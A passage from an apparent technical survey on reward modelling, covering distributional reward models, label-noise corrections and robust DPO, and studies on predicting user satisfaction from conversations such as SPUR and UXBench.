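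A reward model trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula provably ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives, regardless of how much each person gains or loses. If an answer that leaves out a grant is 1 point better for 80% of users and 10 points worse for the other 20%, it wins 80% of comparisons with an answer that includes the grant, but leaves users 1.2 points worse off on average.

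Their alternative gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92% of comparisons. If both are 2, it should win only 64%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability whenever a labeller prefers A. A second version spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, so it can have two peaks. In either version, the spread stands for differences in hidden context and would remain even with unlimited data.

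One measure of the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset is the variance of the mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within answers. The result was 0.89 for comparisons of which answer was more helpful and 0.77 for comparisons of which was less harmful. It fell to 0.53 when the two kinds of comparison were mixed and the model had no indication of which was which.

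The spread also proved useful for safety. The researchers tested the models on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The distributional model with a fixed set of scores did so 32% of the time when the researchers used its average score. When they instead used a score near the bottom of each distribution, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy on harmless requests was only 2 points below the ordinary model's.

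*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large collections of human comparisons and found that labellers had opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers traced most of these conflicts to taste or vague requests. Answer length played a part in 38% and 44% of the conflicts they examined, and errors in only 14% and 24%. Ordinary reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Distributional models were much better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair, raising the AUC by 0.16.

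Newer designs allow score distributions with more varied shapes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats Bradley–Terry as the special case in which every answer's distribution has the same fixed, single-peaked shape. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues start from random noise and refine it step by step into a score, as image generators do to make pictures. Repeating the whole process 32 times gives a distribution that can take any shape.

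Among answers that several people had rated for helpfulness, Wang and colleagues' model predicted score distributions with separate peaks for 63% of those with both high and low ratings, and for 38% of those whose ratings were within a point of each other. Two peaks are therefore weak evidence that people are divided about a particular answer. The distributions were more useful for deciding when to ignore the model. Setting aside the 30% of comparisons in which the two answers' distributions overlapped most raised accuracy on helpfulness from 80.8% to 88.1%. Penalising answers with uncertain scores when choosing the best of three raised accuracy only from 68.2% to 68.6%.

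### When the feeling belongs to someone else

People who compare two answers are describing their own preferences, so one can prefer the short answer, another the long one, and both can be right. An observer who labels a user as annoyed is making a claim about somebody else. A programmer who is furious about a broken test is furious even if ten observers read the reply as neutral, although Aroyo and Welty write that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and most closely related to consensus. A six-to-four split among those observers would show that the reply is ambiguous, but it wouldn't measure how annoyed the programmer is.

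In the sarcasm contest, the people who wrote the replies also rated their own sarcasm, but systems were apparently scored only on the observers' ratings. A system could therefore win by predicting how sarcastic a reply seemed to readers, even if its writer meant it differently.

Keeping the whole distribution of labels does not correct errors that observers share. A distributional label for the thankful messages in Labat and colleagues' customer-service chats would be close to 100% gratitude, and a model could reproduce it exactly and still be wrong about how most of the customers felt.

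The labels used to train a reward model also mix two kinds of variation, one in how users react to an answer and one in how observers read the same reply. If an answer gets "annoyed" labels 60% of the time, it may have clearly annoyed six users in ten, or every user may have written a reply that observers read in two ways. With one observer per reply, the labels look the same in both cases. Using the low end of the distribution makes sense in the first case, because some users really are worse off, but in the second it penalises the answer for its users' ambiguous replies.

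Defenders of distributional labels can reply that feelings are often mixed or vague. The programmer may be relieved that the old error has gone and annoyed about the new one, so "annoyed" and "relieved" are both right. Slight irritation may have no definite point at which it becomes annoyance. If observers draw that line in different places, more of them will choose "annoyed" as the irritation grows, so the split gives some information about the user as well as the text. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues make a similar suggestion about people's thresholds for sarcasm. But a split of six to four could equally come from a furious user whose words hardly show it. Letting observers choose several labels and rate how strong each feeling is would be a better way to capture mixed or mild feelings.

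They also reply that a reward model needs good probabilities whether or not each user has a definite feeling. If about 60% of the users behind evenly worded, ambiguous replies are annoyed, then 0.6 is the right number to learn, and answer A in the earlier example is better than answer B. This is a good argument for distributional labels, but it assumes that the observers' split matches the share of users who are annoyed. If all of A's users were annoyed and each observer independently had a 40% chance of missing it, the majority vote would be closer to the truth, and B would be the better answer.

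The observers' labels fit both explanations equally well, so a developer would need self-reports to choose between them.

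## Whether noise-robust training can repair these labels

Machine-learning researchers have long trained models on labels they know are partly wrong, and have developed methods to limit the damage. Whether those methods can repair mental-state labels depends on what kind of error the labels contain, which is the first question on which the four views disagree. Someone who thinks labellers' errors are random should expect the methods to work well, while someone who thinks observers share the same mistakes should expect them to fail.

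### Three kinds of label noise

Label noise is uniform if every label has the same chance of being wrong. It is class-dependent if the chance depends on the user's true state, for example if labellers miss 30% of frustrated users but wrongly mark 10% of the others as frustrated. It is input-dependent if the chance also depends on the conversation, for example if labellers are more likely to miss frustrated users who write "thanks" than those who swear.

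Researchers often test noise-robust training on uniform or class-dependent noise because they can control the amount. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, object that such noise is unrealistic because real errors depend on the item.

### What uniform noise costs

Suppose each label is wrong with probability *e*, and a model is wrong about a share *R* of users. The model disagrees with a label if the model is wrong and the label is right, which has probability *R*(1 − *e*), or if the model is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − *R*)*e*. Adding these gives

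noisy error = (1 − 2*e*) × true error + *e*.

This formula gives the average scores of models A and B in the earlier test, where 15% of labels were wrong. As long as *e* is below 0.5, the model with the lower true error also has the lower noisy error, so the best classifier is the same with or without the noise.

The noise shrinks the difference between two models to 1 − 2*e* of its true size. A difference half as large takes about four times as many labels to detect, so the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)². *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for training on preferences. If both states are equally common and labellers err independently, the kappa between two labellers is (1 − 2*e*)², so a developer needs about 1/kappa times as many labels.

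| Kappa between labellers | Share of labels that are wrong | Labels needed, compared with correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8% | 1.4 times |
| 0.50 | 15% | 2 times |
| 0.30 | 23% | 3.3 times |
| 0.20 | 28% | 5 times |
| 0.10 | 34% | 10 times |

By this rule, a million labels with a kappa of 0.20 are worth about 200,000 correct ones, which may still be enough. If all the noise were uniform, paying for more labels would make up for modest agreement. But the rule fails if labellers share errors, because shared errors raise kappa and make the labels look better than they are.

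### Errors that depend on the user's state

Labellers probably miss frustration more often than they imagine it, or the reverse, so their errors are unlikely to be uniform. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to correct for this during training. Let *m* be the share of frustrated users whom labellers miss, and *f* the share of other users whom they wrongly mark as frustrated. Let L_F be the model's loss if the user is frustrated and L_N its loss if the user is not. The corrected losses are

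label "frustrated": [(1 − *f*) L_F − *m* L_N] / (1 − *m* − *f*)

label "not frustrated": [(1 − *m*) L_N − *f* L_F] / (1 − *m* − *f*).

Suppose *m* is 0.3, *f* is 0.1, and the model assigns an 80% probability of frustration to a user who is frustrated. With cross-entropy, L_F is 0.22 and L_N is 1.61.

| Label this user may get | Probability | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 70% | 0.22 | −0.47 |
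| Not frustrated | 30% | 1.61 | 1.84 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.22 |

The ordinary loss penalises the model for labellers' mistakes, and its average is almost three times what it should be. The corrected loss averages 0.22, as it would with correct labels. For a single label, the corrected loss can be far off and even negative, so the method needs enough data for these errors to cancel. On an artificial dataset, Natarajan and colleagues' methods classified over 88% of cases correctly after training with 40% of the labels corrupted.

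Without the correction, the model would classify too few users as frustrated. If 60% of the users who write a certain kind of reply are frustrated, labellers who miss 30% of frustrated users and wrongly mark 10% of the others will label only 46% of the whole group as frustrated (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1), so the model classifies these users as not frustrated. It would classify them as frustrated only if the true share exceeded about 67%.

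A reward model that only has to rank answers does not need the correction, provided that the error rates are the same for every answer. If a share *p* of users are frustrated by an answer, labellers mark 0.1 + 0.6*p* of users as frustrated, so an answer that frustrates more users still gets more "frustrated" labels.

### Estimating the error rates

Natarajan and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows *m* and *f*. In their experiments, they chose these values by testing different ones on data held back from training. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method instead estimates each labeller's error rates from several people's labels for the same items. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority label, and counts how often each labeller disagrees with it. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to labellers who seem reliable, and repeats both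 steps until the estimates settle.

The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose half of all users are frustrated, two labellers have the error rates above, and a third mislabels only 5% of frustrated users and 5% of the others. If only the third labeller marks a user as frustrated, there is about a 68% chance that the user is frustrated.

The method assumes that labellers err independently once the user's true state is fixed. Suppose three labellers, all with the error rates above, read a reply from a frustrated user who is too polite to complain, and none marks the user as frustrated. The method would give this user less than a 4% chance of being frustrated, because it treats three misreadings of the same polite words as three separate pieces of evidence.

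Later versions allow reliability to vary from item to item. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues, 2019) uses one neural network to predict the correct label and another to predict whether a given labeller will be reliable on a given text. But the model assumes that an unreliable labeller picks a label at random, whereas people who miss sarcasm all pick the literal meaning.

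These methods also need several labels for the same item, which developers rarely buy. Dawson and Polikar avoid this need by training a separate model of each labeller, which predicts how that person would have labelled everyone else's items. This could help a company whose labellers each read different conversations, but not one that uses a single AI judge to label every conversation.

Confident learning needs only one label per item. A model predicts each item's label without having trained on that item, and the method flags labels that differ from the model's confident predictions. It uses these mismatches to estimate how often items in each true class get each wrong label. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program for confident learning, on five datasets used to train reward models. It flagged between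 1.4% and 6.1% of the labels in three of them, 39% in HH-RLHF (a collection of human comparisons from Anthropic) and 48% in SHP (based on Reddit users' preferences).

The two highest figures are hard to accept as error rates. If 48% of SHP's labels were wrong at random, a developer would need roughly 500 times as many labels as if all were correct, and a model trained on them would identify the wrong ones poorly. Many of the flagged labels probably reflect differences of taste. A low figure doesn't show that the labels are correct either, because a model that has learned the labellers' shared mistakes will not flag the labels that contain them.

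### Robust losses and discarded examples

Some loss functions resist label noise without any estimate of the error rates. A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant, C. For example, absolute error is the distance between the predicted probability and the label, so a prediction of 0.8 has a loss of 0.2 if the label is 1 and 0.8 if the label is 0, and the two always add up to 1. With a symmetric loss, a wrong label changes the loss from L to C − L. If every label has the same probability *e* of being wrong, the average loss is (1 − 2*e*)L + *e*C, and the same predictions minimise it as would without noise, provided *e* is below one half.

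Cross-entropy isn't a symmetric loss, but Olmin and Lindsten (2022) prove in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* that with unlimited data it also leads to the right classifications. With two classes, this holds even if the error rate varies between inputs, provided that for each input the rate is below one half and the same for both classes.

They also prove that making a model's accuracy robust to label errors does not make its probabilities calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the users it gives a 70% chance of being satisfied are satisfied. Random errors make a model trained with cross-entropy underconfident. In Olmin and Lindsten's demonstration on artificial data, flipping about 20% of the labels lowered accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.4% but made the model visibly less certain.

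Absolute error has the opposite fault. The prediction that minimizes it is 1 whenever more than half of users are satisfied, so an answer that satisfies 55% of them gets the same score as one that satisfies 95%. This is a serious defect in a reward model, which is meant to tell such answers apart.

Input-dependent noise can make a reward model rank answers in the wrong order even when it classifies each one correctly. Suppose answer A satisfies 90% of users and answer B satisfies 70%, but labellers misread 40% of the replies to A and only 5% of the replies to B, because the replies to A are more ambiguous. A is then labelled "satisfied" 58% of the time and B 68%. A model trained on these labels correctly predicts that most users like both answers, but it scores B higher. Accuracy at predicting whether individual users are satisfied is therefore a poor test of whether the noise has damaged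 a reward model.

A model can also memorise wrong labels. Olmin and Lindsten randomly changed up to half of the labels on pictures of digits and trained small networks on them. Networks trained with cross-entropy eventually matched nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and got worse at reading new digits. Networks trained with absolute error seemed to resist memorising the wrong labels, but this was because training had got stuck early, not because of anything in the theory of symmetric losses. When the researchers started from the weights of a network that had already memorised the wrong labels, training with absolute error left them memorised and gave a lower training loss than starting from scratch.

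Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Sample selection exploits this by discarding examples on which the model still has a high loss after some training, since their labels are more likely to be wrong. Pan and colleagues' method compares each label with the model's scores for similar texts and discards the share that fits worst. They tested it on three datasets after flipping some of the training labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about answer safety, an ordinarily trained reward model explained 64% of the variation in the original scores, and one trained with their method explained 77%. Fifteen other noise-robust methods fell in between. On the other two datasets, their method raised the figure from 9% to 31% and from 40% to 46%.

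Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on correct labels being more consistent with similar texts than wrong ones are. Sarcastic thanks could reverse this. Suppose 100 annoyed users reply with sarcastic thanks and labellers recognise the sarcasm in only 20 of the replies. The 80 wrong labels fit the general pattern that thanks means satisfaction, and the 20 correct ones look like outliers. A method that discards outliers would remove the only labels the model could have used to learn about sarcasm.

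### Why the labels cannot reveal input-dependent error

Suppose many users see a certain kind of answer, and labellers mark 60% of them as satisfied. If a share *p* of the users are satisfied and labellers misread a share ε of them, then

share marked "satisfied" = (1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*).

The developer observes only the left-hand side, and many combinations of *p* and ε produce the same 60%.

| Users who are satisfied | Users whom labellers misread | Users marked "satisfied" |
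|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 70% | 25% | 60% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 60% |
| 100% | 40% | 60% |

More labels would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't show which row is true. If the noise is uniform, labels on other answers can rule out some rows. For example, if labellers mark 95% of users as satisfied with another answer, the error rate for that answer can't be above 5%, and the same limit applies to every answer. If the noise is input-dependent, the limit applies only to that other answer.

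Correcting labels for an average error rate can leave answers in the wrong order. In the earlier example of misread sarcasm, labellers marked 52% of users as dissatisfied after a broken repair and 57% after a vague explanation, although the true figures were 80% and 60%. If equal numbers of users saw each answer, labellers missed 22% of dissatisfied users overall. Correcting both figures for this average gives 67% for the broken repair and 73% for the vague explanation, so the vague explanation still wrongly appears worse. Correcting each figure for its own miss rate (35% and 5%) gives the true figures, but this requires error rates for each kind of answer, which the labels do not contain.

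Politeness, sarcasm and culture make the error rate vary between conversations. Labellers are more likely to miss dissatisfaction in a reply that contains thanks or an apology. Users are probably more sarcastic after a bad answer. Labellers from a country where people complain bluntly may mistake a complaint like "Perhaps there is another way?" for a neutral question. The reward model's input includes the language, the topic and the answer, so it can learn which conversations get undeservedly good labels and score the answers in them too highly.

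Even when label noise comes only from honest uncertainty, it tends to depend on the input. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman model the labels of hard items as coin-flips and argue that these items probably cluster, because certain combinations of features make a text hard to judge. A model can then carry errors over from hard items to easy ones. They report that this harm can persist in the voted perceptron, a simple learning algorithm, no matter how large the dataset is, but that the worst-case harm shrinks with more data for a learner that directly minimises the number of mistakes.

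Three or more labels for each reply would make the error rate easier to estimate, but only if the labellers made their errors independently on that reply. Otherwise a developer must either make an assumption about where the errors occur or find evidence other than the labels.

### Label flips in preference data

An error in preference data is a flip, which records the worse answer as the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with a 2-point reward lead over another should win 88% of comparisons. If labellers flip 20% of comparisons at random, it wins only 73%, and an ordinary reward model learns a lead of about 1 point. A 4-point lead shrinks to about 1.3. Flips at a constant rate below one half therefore preserve the order of two answers but shrink large differences more than small ones.

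Much of the research on flips concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer depends on how much more likely the assistant is to write it after training than before. A "conservative" version of DPO treats each pair as correct with probability 1 − *e* and flipped with probability *e*. This makes the assistant less confident but leaves the loss biased. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust version removes the bias by using

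[(1 − *e*) × loss as labelled − *e* × loss if reversed] / (1 − 2*e*),

which is Natarajan and colleagues' correction with equal error rates in both directions. The same formula works for training a reward model.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested noise-robust training on an assistant that had to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference and flipped 40% of them at random. Robust DPO earned an average reward of 0.99, the same as with correct labels, while ordinary DPO earned 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model and then optimised the assistant against it, the average reward was 0.94 with the correction and 0.78 without. These are impressive results for labels with so little information, but the flips were uniform, and the method corrected for that kind of noise.

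Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, flipped labels based on features of the pair, such as the length of the answers. They always flipped some kinds of pair and never flipped others. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. The table shows how often a small language model preferred the better answer on test pairs with no added flips.

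| Training pairs flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| 20% | 59% | 62% | 70% |
| 40% | 52% | 48% | 71% |

Robust DPO, which had worked with 40% of labels flipped uniformly in an easier task, did slightly worse than chance here. Flipping-aware DPO lost almost no accuracy, but its advantage was smaller when measured by the quality of the assistant's own answers. With 40% of pairs flipped, the assistant trained this way had a 70% win rate against its starting version, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO.

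Flipping-aware DPO still has the problem of two unknowns. It assumes that the flip probability follows a simple formula based on the answers' length, how predictable their wording is, and how strongly the model prefers one to the other. The researchers simulated flips with a formula of that kind, but they let their method use only length. They prove that the method finds the right flip probabilities quickly if the model's preferences are already accurate, which a developer with noisy labels can't assume. Length and predictability would be weak evidence of whether a user who wrote "thanks" meant it.

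### How much noise reward models tolerate

Reward models usually tolerate random label flips well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted remained competitive with one trained on the original labels. It scored 0.80 on RewardBench, a standard test, while a model trained on entirely random labels scored 0.53, close to chance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels were wrong. The scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, though it seemed to need more comparisons to emerge clearly.

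*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* generated its labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, so wrong labels were most common when two answers were close in quality. This noise depends on the input, but it does little harm because the better answer in any pair is still more likely to be labeled the winner. The total number of wrong labels matters less than whether they outnumber correct ones on some kinds of input.

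Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested both random and systematic label errors by training two reward models on about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of the pairs at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy was still above 61% with 30% flipped. Wu then flipped the 30% of pairs on which the answers were closest. The smaller model disagreed with a model trained on the original labels about 40% of the time, compared with 20% when 30% of pairs were flipped at random and 44% when half were, which leaves no information in the labels.

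Accuracy also misses damage from random flips. Flipping 16% of labels halved the average difference between the scores of better and worse answers in the smaller model, and flipping 33% did the same in the larger one. Reward also became more correlated with length as noise increased. In the smaller model, the correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of pairs flipped. When labels give a weaker signal, the models seem to rely more on superficial features.

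Some methods appear to tolerate even more noise, but part of their success may not come from the labels. *PaTaRM* (2025) compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with one that scores answers against written criteria. With half the labels flipped at random, the ordinary model fell to chance, while the criteria-based model stayed well above chance. Since such labels carry no information, the second model must have relied on what its underlying language model had already learned. A reward model for users' feelings could likewise draw on general knowledge, such as that people dislike broken code, but that knowledge comes from human writing and may include the same misreadings as the labels.

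Results are even more favourable on tasks with checkable answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the correct answers used to reward a model with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% replaced, performance stayed close to normal in most settings, and Qwen models still improved at maths and science with 70% replaced. But Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%. A single wrong method rarely accounts for the wrong answers to many maths problems, whereas the simple rule "thanks means satisfied" fits thousands of conversations.

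A developer may not notice when noise has damaged a reward model. Wu found that statistical tests could detect random flips in as few as 10% of labels, but the tests required training several models or comparing the model with one known to be clean. Otherwise people may have to find the errors by hand. Wu notes that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, even though fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

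## How well satisfaction can be inferred from conversations

In most studies of noise-robust training, researchers know which labels are wrong because they corrupted the labels themselves. They don't have that knowledge with real users, but they can check guesses about satisfaction against what users did, such as pressing a button, complaining or coming back. Researchers began doing this long before AI assistants became popular.

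### From telephone systems to Alexa

In 1997, Marilyn Walker and colleagues proposed PARADISE, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems. Users answer a questionnaire after a conversation, and linear regression estimates how much their satisfaction depends on whether the task succeeded and on features of the conversation such as the number of turns. A developer can then use the regression weights to estimate satisfaction in conversations that have no questionnaire.

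Twenty years later, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, used estimated satisfaction as a reward. Three experts had rated every turn of 200 calls to a bus information service from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied), and the researchers trained a classifier to predict the median rating. The classifier ignored what callers said. It used 16 measurements, such as how confident the speech recogniser was and how often the system repeated a question. On average across the five ratings, it identified 55% of cases correctly, compared with 69% for people, but it was within one point 89% of the time. For a conversation of *T* turns with a final estimated rating of *q*, the reward was

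R = 5(*q* − 1) − *T*,

so a six-turn conversation rated 4 earned 9.

The researchers then had paid volunteers phone a restaurant-information system as it learned. The version rewarded for estimated satisfaction completed as many tasks as one rewarded for success, and its callers were slightly more satisfied. In simulations with noisy speech recognition, however, it sometimes completed fewer tasks. With 15% recognition errors, it succeeded at finding hotels in Cambridge 66% of the time, while the version rewarded for success did so 79% of the time.

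Ultes and colleagues preferred experts' ratings because users' own ratings vary so much. But a system rewarded with callers' own ratings did about as well as one rewarded with experts' ratings, and its callers were slightly more satisfied. The variation in callers' ratings didn't prevent the system from learning from them.

*Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (Park, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon combined users' own answers with annotators' labels for Alexa, its voice assistant. Alexa asked a small sample of users "Did I answer your question?" and collected 1.3 million responses. Amazon trained one model on these responses and another on 500,000 labels from annotators. If a user had answered, the system used that answer. Otherwise it used the first model if that model covered the type of request and its confidence was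 high, and the second model in all other cases. The combination raised the share of dissatisfying turns that the system detected by 28.7%, and the precision of its detections by 4.4%.

Trained annotators also labelled 4,729 turns on which users had answered yes or no. Their labels matched the users' answers 97.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.79, which is unusually high agreement between observers and users. Park and colleagues warn that the sample favours satisfied users, since Alexa could not ask people who interrupted it or told it to stop. If users and annotators gave negative verdicts equally often, the agreement rate and kappa imply that about 7% of the turns were dissatisfying. Always guessing "satisfied" would then have matched users about 93% of the time.

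### Rubrics learned from thumbs

Measurements chosen for a bus service may not suit an assistant that also writes poems and explains tax law. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, had a language model write the criteria instead. Their method, called SPUR, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and lists up to three ways in which each user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
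2. GPT-4 condenses these lists, one batch at a time, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
3. For each new conversation, GPT-4 decides which signs are present and scores from 1 to 10 how much each one is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction. The final score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction.

The signs of satisfaction for Bing Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, included gratitude and follow-up questions, and the signs of dissatisfaction included repetition and errors. The programmer's "great, thanks a lot" might score 8 for gratitude, but the broken repair might score 9 for errors, for a total of −1. Other evidence can outweigh the thanks in such a rubric, but not under a rule that counts any thanks as satisfaction.

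After learning from about 400 rated Copilot conversations, SPUR predicted whether users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down with an F1 score of 75.4 out of 100. GPT-4 scored 68.3 without a rubric and 61.9 when given two example conversations, apparently because it relied too much on the examples. Linear regression on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, is much simpler than SPUR and scored nearly as well, at 73.3. SPUR's clearest advantage is that a developer can see which signs produced a score.

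The rubrics do not transfer well. On three collections of conversations about tasks such as booking, rubrics learned from the same collection beat the Copilot rubrics by 9% to 21%. Lin and colleagues also tried an ordinary reward model, trained on people's preferences between answers, and found that it predicted satisfaction poorly. They suggest this is because its labels did not come from the person in the conversation.

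During a week of Copilot traffic, thumbs feedback was more positive than the feedback in users' messages. A reward model trained only on thumbs would therefore miss many of the complaints in those messages.

### Predicting likes and dislikes

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the most comprehensive test so far of whether models can predict users' reactions. It is based on conversations that users of a large Chinese AI assistant had agreed to share. Explicit feedback was rare, with only 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions (0.16%), so the researchers also looked for implicit signs of dissatisfaction.

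An answer counted as skimmed if the user's next message arrived within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per unit of the answer's length. A message counted as a repeat or rephrasing if its wording closely resembled that of the user's previous message. A search for fixed patterns of words identified complaints and dismissals. A language model then checked the matches.

| Negative signal | Number in 40,000 sessions |
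|---|---|
| Repeated request | 10,337 |
| Rephrased request | 4,773 |
| Skimmed answer | 756 |
| Complaint | 199 |
| Dismissal | 187 |
| Explicit dislike | 65 |

Repeats and rephrasings make up 93% of these signals, but they are ambiguous, since someone who liked a poem may ask for another in the same words. The rule for skimming is also crude, because it would count a satisfied user who needed only the first line and replies quickly. If the researchers measured length in characters, the rule covers any answer longer than 200 characters that gets a reply within 30 seconds, and typical answers in the benchmark were long enough to qualify, at about 800.

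For the main test, the researchers chose 1,000 answers with positive feedback and 1,000 with negative feedback. Each model read the conversation up to and including the answer, but not the user's next message, and predicted whether the user was satisfied. The table shows some of the 26 general models and a reward model the researchers trained for this task.

| Model | All answers | Good answers | Bad answers |
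|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2% | 92.7% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 91.6% | 49.3% |
| Hunyuan 3 Preview | 64.3% | 95.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Trained reward model | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

Half the answers were bad, so chance agreement is 50%. An accuracy of 75.3% therefore corresponds to a kappa of 0.51 with the users, compared with 0.54 for the trained model. AI models had screened the test cases for credibility and representativeness, so real traffic probably contains more unclear cases. The models tested were all older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

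People found the task hard too. Three experts with experience in customer-service call centres each judged 50 cases and got 68%, 74% and 66% right (kappas between 0.32 and 0.48). With so few cases, each percentage could easily be off by 10 points, so it isn't clear that the best models beat the experts. But the experts recognised 72–76% of the bad answers, more than any general model did.

The trained reward model learned from 17,106 answers with explicit feedback, about half of it positive. Hong and colleagues collected this feedback in May 2026 and the test cases between January and March, so no conversation appeared in both. They didn't filter the feedback for quality, which suggests raw likes and dislikes are clean enough to learn from.

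The only prompt change that helped the general models was telling them to work out the user's knowledge, goal, emotional state and expectations before judging the answer. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across five models. In the earlier study of social-media posts, telling AI models the writer's age group, gender and race made almost no difference. A user's goal may be more informative than their demographic group, although the two studies also differed in many other ways.

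Finer rating scales did not help models recognise bad answers. Three leading models recognised between 43% and 59% of the bad answers when rating on scales from 1–4 to 1–7, and between 20% and 42% when given detailed scoring rubrics. When the models could answer "neutral", they did so for many of the difficult bad cases, and Claude models did so for as many as 38.5% of the bad cases.

Hong and colleagues also checked the trained model against human preferences. They selected 30 pairs of answers in which the model had rated one good and the other bad. Five experts preferred the "good" answer 83.3% of the time on average. This is encouraging, but 30 pairs are too few to measure the model's accuracy precisely or show where it fails. No user had reacted to these answers, so the check measures only agreement with observers.

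### AI judges' bias towards positive verdicts

All 26 general models were better at recognising good answers than bad ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the dislikes were about style. In an AI-assisted classification of the bad answers, 34% were too wordy or repetitive, 25% left the task incomplete and 11% contained factual errors. AI models may be better at detecting factual errors than wordiness or repetition.

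Part of the bias comes from where each model sets its threshold for calling an answer bad. Suppose each model gives every answer a hidden score for how bad it is and labels the answer bad when the score passes the threshold. Suppose also that the scores of good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width. The figures in the table then imply that the two curves are 1.52 standard deviations apart for Claude Opus 4.7, 1.60 for GPT-5.5 and 1.51 for the trained reward model. On this assumption, the trained model is no better than the best general models at telling good answers from bad, and scores higher because its threshold suits a test in which half the answers are bad. Training did help, since the distance is only 1.27 for Hunyuan 3 Preview, which is from the family on which the researchers built their model.

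The trained model's threshold may be a disadvantage in real traffic, where bad answers are less common. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers are bad and the accuracies in the table still hold.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers recognised | 62 | 72 |
| Good answers wrongly called bad | 98 | 161 |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 81% |

A bias towards positive verdicts distorts a reward model's ranking only if the bias is stronger for some kinds of answer than for others. If AI judges miss complaints about wordiness more often than complaints about wrong facts, as Hong and colleagues suspect, a reward model trained on the judges' labels will score wordy answers too highly.

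AI judges also differ in which models' answers they favour. In one test, three models compared answers to the same 500 requests. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-5.1 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80.6% of comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.1 in 83.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, however, preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to its own in 74.2%. A developer could therefore reverse a ranking by changing the judge.

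The trained reward model's accuracy on one kind of conversation is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Hong and colleagues used it to score replies to users who had just complained, and it rated replies from the best of the 26 models good only 12.8% of the time. But on the main test, it rated 27.6% of bad answers good. At that error rate, even a model whose every reply disappointed the user would score about 28%. The reward model's error rates must therefore differ after a complaint, perhaps because it treats the complaint itself as a sign that the user will stay unhappy.

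### Reading the reaction and the course of the conversation

UXBench tests how well models predict a user's reaction before it happens, as a reward model must do when it scores a new answer. An AI judge that labels old logs usually has an easier task, because it can also read the user's next message.

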